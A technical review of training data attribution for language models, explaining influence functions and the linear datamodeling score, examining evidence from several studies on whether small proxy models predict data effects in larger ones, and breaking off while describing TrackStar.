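# Does training data attribution that works on small language models also work at frontier scale?

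## What is attribution accuracy, and why is it measured on small models?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. A large language model learns by adjusting its parameters (numerical weights) to better predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. If the model gets a date wrong or recites a stranger's address, its developers may want to know which of the many millions of documents in that text are responsible. An attribution method takes one such output, called the query, and assigns every training example a numerical attribution score. Developers use these scores to debug models, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and choose better data for the next model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add the commercial use of crediting and compensating people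 who hold rights in the data.

An attribution score is accurate if it matches the training example's actual effect, which is usually defined by a counterfactual. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's predictions would change if a particular example were removed from the training set. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. To measure it, researchers train one model on the whole dataset and another on everything except that example, then compare the two on the query. They usually compare the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. If the loss on the query is higher without the example, the example helped.

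Measuring this for every example takes one retraining per example. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used a corpus of 365 million passages, so this would have taken 365 million retrainings of a model that is expensive to train even once.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from gradients and curvature, without any retraining. For a training example z and a query q it is

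influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where L is the loss and all three factors come from the finished model.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each entry of the training gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z responds to a small change in one parameter. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how the loss surface curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a change in the parameters. This change is small in directions where the surface curves steeply, because moving the parameters that way would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, and large in directions where the surface is nearly flat. Multiplying by the query gradient ∇L(q) then gives the resulting change in the loss on the query.

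The derivation is short. At a minimum of the training loss the gradients of all n examples cancel. Take z away, and a gradient of ∇L(z)/n remains unopposed, so the parameters slide until the slope of the loss surface has changed by that amount. To a first approximation the change in slope is H times the displacement, which makes the displacement H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying by the query gradient gives the predicted rise in the query's loss, and since 1/n is the same for every example, a ranking can ignore it. (Koh and Liang wrote the formula for adding weight to an example, so theirs carries a minus sign.)

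A model with two parameters might have a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and a training example with gradient (1, 1). Multiplying that gradient by the inverse Hessian gives (0.01, 1). The example's influence is then 0.01 on a query with gradient (1, 0), which depends only on the first parameter, and 1 on a query with gradient (0, 1). Without the Hessian, both influences would be 1.

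All of this assumes a true minimum with upward curvature in every direction. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train them to convergence and that their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions. The usual fixes make the Hessian invertible again, but the result estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. Size is also a problem. A model with 286 million parameters has a Hessian with about 8 × 10¹⁶ entries, so every practical method, including the widely used EK-FAC, approximates it. Researchers therefore apply to language models an approximation to a formula whose assumptions fail, and only experiments can show how good that approximation is.

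### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining a model once with one document left out is a poor experiment, because removing one document among millions can easily change the model less than changing the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) proposed removing data in bulk instead. Its linear datamodeling score (LDS) has become the standard retraining test, which checks attribution scores against models retrained on changed data.

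The tester draws random subsets of the training set, often half of it each time, trains a model on each subset and records that model's output on the query. The attribution method predicts each output by summing the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation (Spearman) between predictions and outputs, averaged over many queries. It is 1 when the rankings match perfectly and about 0 when the scores are uninformative.

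Suppose six training examples, A to F, have attribution scores of 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −2 for some query. Five models, each retrained on three of the six examples, give the query's text the log-probabilities below.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Measured log-probability | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 5 | −2.1 | 4 | 1 |
| A, D, E | 6 | 4 | −2.0 | 5 | 1 |
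| B, D, E | 4 | 3 | −2.6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C, F | 3 | 2 | −2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| D, E, F | −1 | 1 | −2.8 | 2 | 1 |

For n subsets without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)). The squared differences add up to 4, so the LDS is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five subsets, this high score is weak evidence of accuracy. Eight of the 120 possible orderings agree with the measured order at least this well, so random scores would reach 0.8 about once in fifteen tries. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are needed in practice. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae et al., 2024) used 100 subsets and trained on each of them with several seeds. M subsets and R seeds require M × R training runs.

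The extra seeds matter because training noise lowers the score even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. When R seeds are averaged per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is too small by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of data. They measured a median λ of 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and 0.39 for GPT-2 small, a language model of 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With one seed per subset, a perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. A lower LDS on a larger model could thus come from noisier training as well as from worse attribution.

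The LDS compares only ranks, not magnitudes, so multiplying every score in the worked example by a thousand would still give an LDS of 0.8. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this objection to rank correlations and reports prediction errors alongside them. Because the predictions are sums, the LDS also doesn't measure whether a method captures how documents combine, for instance that either of two near-duplicates matters only when the other is missing. In one of that paper's tasks, with twelve groups of data, a method's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.164 with the retrained outcomes, compared with 0.031 for the sums of its scores.

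### Weaker checks

Retraining a large model hundreds of times is infeasible, so researchers working at that scale settle for evidence that takes less compute to gather. Chang and colleagues, whose largest model has 8 billion parameters, use a tail-patch test. They take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single high-scoring example with the training settings unchanged, and measure the change in the probability of the query's text. They average this change over the ten highest-scoring examples for each query and over 5,415 factual queries. In their largest model, examples chosen by their own method, TrackStar, raised the probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for examples chosen by BM25, a classical search algorithm that matches words without using the model.

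The test takes very little compute, but it measures the effect of adding an example at the very end of training, whereas the leave-one-out effect measures what would change if the model had never trained on that example. A model may have learned a common fact so early and so thoroughly that another pass over the source changes nothing. The test also covers only the top of the ranking, so it misses influential documents that a method overlooked. It probably favours gradient methods too, because the effect of one small training step is, to a first approximation, the product of the query gradient and a rescaled training gradient, which is close to what those methods compute.

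In a retrieval test, researchers pick facts whose supporting documents they already know and check whether the attribution method ranks those documents highest. Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, where an average of 2.5 sentences state each fact. They report recall@10, the share of facts with a supporting sentence among the ten highest-scoring sentences, and the mean reciprocal rank, the average across facts of one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked supporting sentence. If that sentence ranks first for one fact and fourth for another, the mean is (1 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63.

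The order of the methods reverses on retrieval, where BM25 reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 and TrackStar 0.365. Yet a training step on the known supporting sentences raised the probability of the fact by only 0.52%, much less than a step on the documents TrackStar chose. A document can state a fact without causing the model to predict it, and some of the documents that do cause it may only mention the right names. A method's retrieval score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about its causal accuracy.

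Sindlinger and colleagues made the retrieval test stricter by adding a small amount of retraining. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without any sentence that had a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). This let them confirm that the behaviour came from the removed sentences before checking whether those sentences were among the top-scoring examples. The method takes one extra training run per grammatical property, and they used it with up to 5.6 billion training tokens. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the chosen property.

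### What retraining costs

Arithmetic keeps the full retraining test on small models. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations: for each token, about two per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to compute the gradients. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, ran the test on pretraining, the long initial phase of training on general text. Their smallest model has 286 million parameters and trained on 2.7 billion tokens, which comes to

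6 × (2.86 × 10⁸) × (2.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

They used 256 subsets. That many full-length runs would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, but each subset kept only 30% of the data, so one run on each subset takes closer to 3.6 × 10²⁰ in total.

In mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Later models may well have used more, since Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

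| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations, one run | Operations, 256 full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagli and colleagues, smallest | 286 million | 2.7 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Dagli and colleagues, largest | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| Chang and colleagues, largest | 8 billion | 320 billion (two passes over 160 billion) | 1.5 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
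| Grok 4 | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

One run of Grok 4 thus took about 100 million times the compute of one run of the 286-million-parameter model, and about 400,000 times the compute of all 256 runs. Even with subsets of 30%, the test on Grok 4 would take as much compute as 77 full training runs of the model. Waiting for cheaper hardware does not help much. At fivefold growth a year, a single flagship run would use that much compute in a little under three years, but the test would be just as far out of reach for the flagship models of that time.

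The gaps in parameters and tokens are harder to state because developers often disclose too little. For several large models, Epoch AI had to infer even the compute from benchmark performance. The smallest model of Dagli and colleagues trained on about nine tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Grok 4 would have 3 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, each about 10,000 times the smaller model's figure. The real split surely differs, in part because frontier developers also spend compute on reinforcement learning. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, describes 2026 hardware serving models with "many trillions" of parameters but calls Grok 4 undersized. That would shift more of the gap into tokens, but the claim is an outsider's inference and deserves little weight.

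Better statistics make LDS only slightly more practical to measure on larger models. The corrections of Vary and colleagues reproduce a standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. Their experiments on GPT-2 small still used 8,000 runs (400 subsets with 20 seeds each), and each run was a short fine-tuning on half of 4,656 text chunks.

### Four meanings of "it transfers"

Confidence in attribution for frontier models therefore depends on extrapolating from small ones. People who say that attribution "transfers" across scale can mean at least four things. Below, the proxy model is the small model used in place of a larger one, and the target model is the larger model that the conclusion is about.

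1. Changes in data affect small and large models alike. If both train on the same series of altered datasets, their outputs rise and fall together. No attribution method comes into it.
2. A method stays as accurate when applied to a larger model. Scores computed on the large model match retrainings of the large model as well as scores computed on a small model match retrainings of the small one.
3. Scores computed on a proxy model predict effects in the target model. Here the scores come from one model and the retrainings from another.
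4. The best method at small scale stays the best. Only the order of the methods counts, whatever happens to their accuracy.

A method may stay accurate on larger models, its scores from a small model may predict the behavior of a large one, and methods may keep their ranking as models grow, but evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. Suppose that removing any document had exactly the same effect on a small and a large model, but that approximations to the Hessian grew cruder with size. Scores from the small model would then predict the large model's behavior better than the large model's own scores did. Or suppose that a method was equally accurate on both models, but that the large model relied on different documents, perhaps because it had memorized passages that the small one could not. The small model's scores would then be useless for the large one. The ranking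 can also change while a method's accuracy holds. A method with an LDS of 0.30 at both sizes loses its lead to one whose LDS rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

If attribution scores predict a small model's outputs, and those outputs correlate with a large model's, it is safe to conclude that the scores also predict the large model's outputs only when both correlations are near 1. If, across the retrained subsets, both correlations are 0.9, then the scores must correlate with the large model's outputs at 0.62 or more. But LDS values for language model pretraining are much lower; the best that Dagli and colleagues report for their 286-million-parameter model is 0.16. If the scores correlate with the small model's outputs at 0.2 instead of 0.9, their correlation with the large model's outputs can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61.

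Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested two of the claims separately in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. To see whether changes in data affect small and large models alike, they trained language models of several sizes on ten different data distributions and compared the losses. To see whether proxy scores predict a target model, they computed LDS values for image classifiers. With language models, they tested proxy scores only indirectly, by using them to choose training data for a larger model. The paper therefore does not show that a small language model's attribution scores match retrainings of a large one.

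## Do changes in training data affect small and large language models alike?

Attribution scores from a small model are useful for predicting a large model's behavior only if training data affects both models similarly. The most direct evidence comes from language models that Khaddaj and colleagues trained on ten different datasets.

### Ten datasets, from 40 million to 760 million parameters

Their large model has 760 million parameters, the most that an academic computing budget allowed, and the smallest proxy has 40 million. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the "Chinchilla" rule, which makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so under this rule it grows with the square of the model's size. The 57-million-parameter proxy is 13 times smaller than the large model and took about 175 times less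 compute to train. The 40-million-parameter proxy is 19 times smaller and took about 370 times less.

Six of the ten datasets were a random sample of text, arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, Semantic Scholar articles and Markdown files from code repositories. Selection algorithms had picked the other four to suit SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about a given paragraph. Khaddaj and colleagues then measured each model's loss on six test sets. For every test set this gives ten pairs of losses, and R² measures how well a straight line predicts the large model's loss from the small model's, with 1 meaning perfectly. The 57-million-parameter proxy did well on all but one:

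| Test set | Content | R² |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | web text | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the sensible continuation of a passage | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | predicting the last word of a passage | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | a mixture of many text sources | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | questions about a given paragraph | 0.65 |

An R² of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, so even the worst result, on SQuAD, is still useful. But the exception is awkward because four of the ten datasets had been chosen for SQuAD, and choosing data for a particular behaviour is one of the main uses of attribution. With the 40-million-parameter proxy, agreement was weak on both SQuAD and TriviaQA but still strong on the other four test sets.

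Proxy models can be informative about tasks they cannot do. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects, some small models answered no better than chance, yet their losses closely tracked the large model's. This happens because accuracy improves only when the correct answer becomes more probable than every wrong one, while loss responds to any change in the correct answer's probability. If a better dataset raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 15% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on the correct answer falls by ln 3, or about 1.1.

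Averages over a whole test set can hide differences between small and large models on individual questions, which matters because an attribution query is usually about a single output. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for each test item. On the great majority of HellaSwag items, the 57-million-parameter model's loss predicted the large model's well. On SQuAD, the relationship varied widely between items, and for many there was little relation between the two losses.

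They also used proxy models to choose training data. Their selection method, DsDm, estimates how much each training example helps on a target task and keeps the most helpful ones. They computed these estimates with proxies of 125 million to 760 million parameters, selected data from a corpus of 160 billion tokens, and trained the large, 760-million-parameter model on each selection. Every selection beat random data on both target tasks, SQuAD and LAMBADA. The benefit began to shrink only when the proxy's training compute fell to a quarter of the large model's, which corresponds to about half as many parameters under the Chinchilla rule.

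This experiment comes closer to attribution, but it is a lenient test. A selection contains so many examples that it can succeed even if the scores are wrong for most individual documents, as long as they are right for broad kinds of text.

This limitation is stronger for the comparison of losses, which covers ten whole datasets and never the removal of a document. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. The size of the change also matters. Suppose the losses of a small and a large model follow a straight line, except for random differences of about 0.05. R² will be 0.99 if the datasets differ enough to spread the loss with a standard deviation of 0.5,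 but only 0.01 if they differ by a few documents and the standard deviation is 0.005. Some of the mismatch between the models would presumably shrink with the change in data, but the part due to random seeds would not. The two models could therefore show an R² of 0.99 across datasets as different as books and Markdown files, and still have almost no measurable agreement about single documents.

The R² is also based on only ten points, so one or two unusual datasets can account for much of a high value. The largest model in the experiment has 760 million parameters, a size that frontier models exceeded long ago.

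### Choosing a corpus with small runs

Developers face a similar question when they choose a training corpus, and comparisons of corpora cover more datasets, many of them close alternatives. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora include well-known web datasets and variants of them with different filtering, deduplication and mixing. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio, as is common for models that will serve many users.

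They measured decision accuracy, which is the share of the 300 possible pairs of corpora where the small model and the 1-billion-parameter models did better with the same corpus on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Random guessing would score 50%. Models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute, scored about 80%, so they favored the wrong corpus in about 60 pairs.

The rate depends heavily on the benchmark. Decisions based on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were reliable with 100,000 times less compute than the large model used. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the only proxies that did better than trivially were partly trained copies of the large model itself. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer raised the rate on two coding benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. This worked for the same reason that chance-level proxies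 were informative in the experiment of Khaddaj and colleagues. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. The choice of loss also matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which reuses the 25 corpora, warns that loss on generic text correlates poorly with performance on particular tasks.

Some of the wrong decisions concern corpora that perform too similarly to rank reliably. For some corpora, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of as much as 2 percentage points. Other wrong decisions are probably real reversals, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues could not cleanly separate the two kinds of error, though they often saw the trend lines of different corpora cross. None of the eight methods they tried for fitting trends across several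 model sizes led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size, even though such fits should in principle detect crossings.

Even at a fixed model size, the ranking of datasets can change with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 datasets on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, in more than 20,000 training runs. They object that studies such as DataDecide train on every dataset with the same settings, whereas a developer would tune the settings to the dataset, so they tuned their large models separately for each one. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between their ranking of the datasets and the large model's was below 0.75. At learning rates below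 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92. In one case, slightly increasing the learning rate of a 125-million-parameter model reversed the order of a web corpus and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the loss on the validation text changes by approximately

−η · (∇L_val · ∇L_train) + (η²/2) · ∇L_trainᵀ · H · ∇L_train

where H is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term is large when the training data pushes the parameters in a direction that helps on the validation text. The second is the penalty for overshooting where the loss surface curves upward. Suppose dataset A has a gradient product of 1.0 and a curvature product of 40, and dataset B has 0.8 and 10. At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00098 and B by 0.0008, so A is better. At η = 0.02, A lowers it by 0.012 and B by 0.014, so B is better. A tiny learning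 rate leaves only the first term, and its ranking of datasets seems to change little with model size.

These figures agree better with DataDecide's when converted to the same measure. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 corresponds to about 78% correct pairwise decisions, and 0.92 to about 88%. The lower figure is probably more relevant to attribution, because researchers who validate attribution methods on small models usually train those models at standard learning rates. But that figure may exaggerate the effect of scale, since Wang and colleagues tuned only the large models.

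Two further papers support the use of small models as proxies. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that the effect of training-data quality on loss depends only mildly on model size between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) uses proxies of under 100 million parameters to rank 25 datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. It also studies models of up to 32 billion parameters, but at that scale it mainly varies the amount of training data, because training on more datasets would have cost too much. So even the broad rankings, which cover about two dozen datasets, extend only to models of about a billion parameters.

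### When the better data depends on scale

Other experiments have found that the better of two datasets can become the worse one. In an early example, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) compared training CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on 128 million image-caption pairs with training it on only the 10% that a popular filter rated best. After the model had processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered data led by 7.5 percentage points on average across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered data was better. By then the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, and a pair contributes less each time it is repeated. The model's size stayed the same, so longer training was enough to reverse the result.

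In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found the same reversal in language models and showed that it also depends on model size. They compared 670 million tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half the text and the strictest kept 2%, or about 14 million tokens. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five versions. The larger the model, the earlier in training the raw text overtook the filtered versions. For a model of 15 million parameters, the raw text looked unlikely ever to overtake four of the five.

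The larger the pool of text, the more training it takes for raw text to outperform filtered text. Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with text filtered by RefinedWeb, which keeps 13%, on a model of 1 billion parameters. Raw text pulled ahead after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. With a model of 80 million parameters, it pulled ahead on the smallest pool but not on the largest. Extrapolating to a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimated that raw text would pull ahead near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. That pool is 24,000 times the size of the 10-billion-token pool, so the exact figure is very uncertain, but the projection suggests that filtering still helps in today's largest runs.

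A second experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to attribution because it adds particular documents to an otherwise unchanged dataset. Mohri and colleagues took extra web pages, shuffled the words within each, and mixed them into the training text. The added pages made a 15-million-parameter model worse but, after about 11 billion training tokens, improved a 330-million-parameter model at every amount except the largest. Where the effects differ, an accurate attribution method would have to give these documents, as a group, negative scores on the small model and positive scores on the large one. Scores that are correct for the small model could therefore have the wrong sign for the large one.

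Mohri and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why capacity matters. The training data consists of separate tasks, each with a strength that reflects its frequency and size, and the model has room for a limited number of them. It learns the strongest, and each task left out adds the square of its strength to the loss. Suppose there are three useful tasks with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the model has room for two. The loss from the missing task is 1² = 1. If a junk task of strength 2.5 is added, it displaces the second useful task, and the loss on useful text rises to 2² + 1² = 5. A model with room for four tasks learns all of them, so its loss is zero. This explains why junk data harms small models but not large ones. It doesn't explain why large models benefit, which is probably because a shuffled page still contains information about which words occur together.

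The best number of times to repeat scarce data can also depend on model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed a fixed 100 million tokens of specialized text with general web text, always in a four-to-one ratio, and varied the number of passes over the specialized text. On a mathematical and scientific corpus, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 8 passes gave the lower loss, by 0.104. At 520 million, the advantage of 8 passes was 0.524 in one experiment and 0.509 in a repetition with new seeds, and 8 passes gave the lower loss in all twelve paired runs. Extra passes provide more training but also cause overfitting to the repeated text, and in their fitted formula the harm from overfitting grows faster with model size than the benefit of more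 training.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, studied fine-tuning, a shorter training phase after pretraining, on mathematics problems. Two stronger models had written several solutions to each problem. For each student model, they selected either the solutions to which that student already gave the highest probability or those to which it gave the lowest. After one pass through the data, the familiar, high-probability solutions were better on nearly every benchmark at every size. After five passes, the results on ten benchmarks depended on the student:

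| Student's parameters | High-probability solutions better | Low-probability solutions better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

These students differ in more than size. They come from two generations of Qwen models, and the 7-billion-parameter student is specialized in mathematics. Six of the 15 wins for low-probability solutions at 7 and 8 billion parameters are by less than two percentage points. Each student also had its own selection of solutions, so the experiment shows that the effect of a rule for choosing data can reverse with scale, but it does not directly show that the same solutions changed in value.

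### Why both sets of results can be true

A correlation mostly reflects the large differences between datasets, while most of the reversals occur between datasets with similar losses. Suppose five datasets give a small model losses of 5.00, 4.50, 4.00, 3.50 and 3.45, and a large model losses of 4.00, 3.50, 3.00, 2.45 and 2.50. R² is 0.997, yet the small model's best dataset is the large model's second best. The small model is reliable here for avoiding bad data, but not for finding the best data or determining which of two similar documents mattered more.

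The two groups of experiments also trained their models differently. Khaddaj and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters, and Wang and colleagues never repeated data. Goyal and colleagues, Mohri and colleagues, and Wang and Kanamori found their reversals by training long enough to use the same text many times. Researchers can reproduce that repetition in a small proxy run if they shrink the dataset along with the model, but the proxy still lacks the large model's capacity. The shuffled web pages' change from harmful to helpful depended on capacity as well as training time. Agreement between small and large models is therefore most credible for ordinary text that both see about equally often, and least credible for text that only the larger model has the capacity to use.

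When the value of data changes steadily with model size, several small models can reveal a trend that a single one would miss. Wang and Kanamori tested seven repetition counts, or numbers of passes over the data, on models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters. They extrapolated each count's disadvantage to larger sizes and kept the three most promising. On both medical and legal text, these three included the best of the seven at 200 million and at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter model would have made the loss at 520 million higher than with the best of the three, by 0.854 on medical text and 2.492 on legal text. Picking a single count was less reliable. On the mathematical and scientific corpus, a simpler formula fitted to the models of 35 and 50 million parameters predicted that four passes would be best at 520 million, about ten times the size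 of the larger model, but eight were better.

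## Does a method stay as accurate when it is applied to a larger model?

Even if training data affects small and large models in the same way, an attribution method may be less accurate on the large one. Testing this directly requires running the same method and the same retraining test on models of several sizes. For pretraining, Dagli and colleagues came closest to this when they measured the LDS of several methods on 500 held-out texts, using four language models of one design with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters.

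### LDS from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters

LoGra, one of the two methods that matter most here, is an influence-function method that avoids storing full gradients. It multiplies the gradient matrix for each weight matrix on both sides by thin random matrices, which shrinks it to a small square matrix. Dagli and colleagues shrank each gradient to 8 × 8, so 64 numbers represent it, however large the weight matrix is. An approximate Hessian for so few numbers is small enough to invert.

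STRIDE, their own method, does not use gradients for individual training examples. It assigns each example to 10 of 1,000 overlapping subsets. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the activations (the model's internal signals) in one of the later layers. The model's weights stay frozen, but the adjustment makes the model better at predicting that subset's text, much as extra training on the subset would. STRIDE then measures how much each adjustment changes the loss on a query, and a sparse regression finds a small set of training examples that could explain the 1,000 changes. For example, a document gets a high score if it belongs to exactly the ten subsets whose adjustments sharply reduce the loss. A typical query had non-zero scores for only 53 to 56 examples, out of as many as 11.4 million.

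| Method | Source of the scores | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | adjusted activations | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep | a text encoder trained on many small fine-tuning runs | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | too slow |
| LoGra | compressed gradients | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE | a general-purpose text encoder | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF | shared words, with rare words counting more | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
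| RDS | similarity of the model's final activations | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 |

LoGra scores almost the same at 1.38 billion parameters as at 286 million, and STRIDE scores slightly higher. However, scores at different sizes may not be directly comparable. At 537 million, STRIDE, AirRep, LoGra, GTE and TF-IDF all scored about 13% higher than at 286 million, and at 897 million all five were back within 3% of their scores at 286 million. GTE and TF-IDF do not use the model, so a change in its gradients or activations is very unlikely to explain the rise. It is more likely that the test itself changed, because training noise lowers every method's LDS by the same factor, and that factor can differ between sizes.

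Dividing by TF-IDF's score removes any such shared factor. STRIDE scores 1.88, 1.88, 1.85 and 1.87 times as high as TF-IDF at the four sizes, and LoGra 1.34, 1.34, 1.32 and 1.28 times. On this measure, STRIDE keeps its accuracy, while LoGra's falls by about 5%. That drop is uncertain because Dagli and colleagues write that LoGra could not run to completion at 1.38 billion parameters, and they do not explain how they obtained a score for it.

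The steady scores are only weak evidence that accuracy holds up in larger models, mainly because they are so low. An LDS of 0.167 means that STRIDE's predictions account for about 3% of the variation in the ranks of the subset models, and the figure for LoGra is 1.3%. TF-IDF, which only compares words, reaches three quarters of LoGra's score, so much of that score may arise because a model predicts a text better after training on similar ones. The part that depends on the model's own gradients could deteriorate with size, but it may be so small that a large change in it would go unnoticed.

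Sampling error makes small changes even harder to detect. A correlation over 256 subsets has a random error of about 0.06. Averaging over 500 queries reduces this error, but by less than if their errors were independent, because all 500 queries use the same 256 subset models. The remaining error could easily hide a drop of about 10% in LoGra's accuracy, from 0.113 to 0.101.

For someone who wants to explain one particular output, the spread in scores between queries matters more than the average. STRIDE's standard deviation across queries rose from 0.074 in the smallest model to 0.131 in the largest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the share of queries on which STRIDE did no better than chance grew from about 2% to 10%. LoGra's standard deviation fell from 0.063 to 0.049 over the same range.

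Two other measures of STRIDE on these models look less steady than the LDS. The Pearson correlation, which compares magnitudes as well as order, fell from 0.153 at 286 million parameters to 0.122 at 1.38 billion. In a tail-patch test, Dagli and colleagues compared a training step on the ten highest-scoring examples with a step on ten random ones. The query's log-probability per token differed by 0.0125 in the smallest model and by at most 0.0025 in the other three. They describe a negative difference as a success, but by their formula the negative values they report would mean that the chosen examples helped less than random ones. With either sign, the effect nearly disappears above 286 million parameters.

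### The undocumented ground truth

An LDS is only as good as the retrained models behind it, and Dagli and colleagues do not explain how they made theirs. In their appendix on metrics, they call the 256 subsets "retraining subsets" and compare each method's predictions with the "true" responses to them. They do not state whether they trained the subset models from random parameters or from the finished model, or for how long. They explicitly describe retraining only for small image and tabular models.

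The computing time required gives some reason for doubt. Dagli and colleagues list a single H100, a data-centre GPU, as their hardware. At 40% of its peak speed, 256 full-length runs of the largest model would take about three years. If each run made only one pass over its subset, which holds 30% of the data, the largest model would take about 11 months and all four model sizes together about 17 months. They may have used more machines than they list, or a shortcut such as training the finished model a little further on each subset. Such a shortcut would probably make the LDS favour gradient methods, as the tail-patch test does.

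So the ground truth is a set of losses on 256 subsets, from models whose training is undocumented. The table is still the best available comparison across sizes, because every method was tested against the same losses, but it is not confirmed that those losses came from full retraining. The table also covers less than a fivefold range in parameter count, which limits extrapolation to frontier models.

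### TrackStar on models of up to 8 billion parameters

For larger models the main evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who pretrained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. They used tail-patch and retrieval tests instead of retraining. Their method, TrackStar, scores a training example z for a query q by

score(z, q) = cosine(G(z), G(q)), where G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V)

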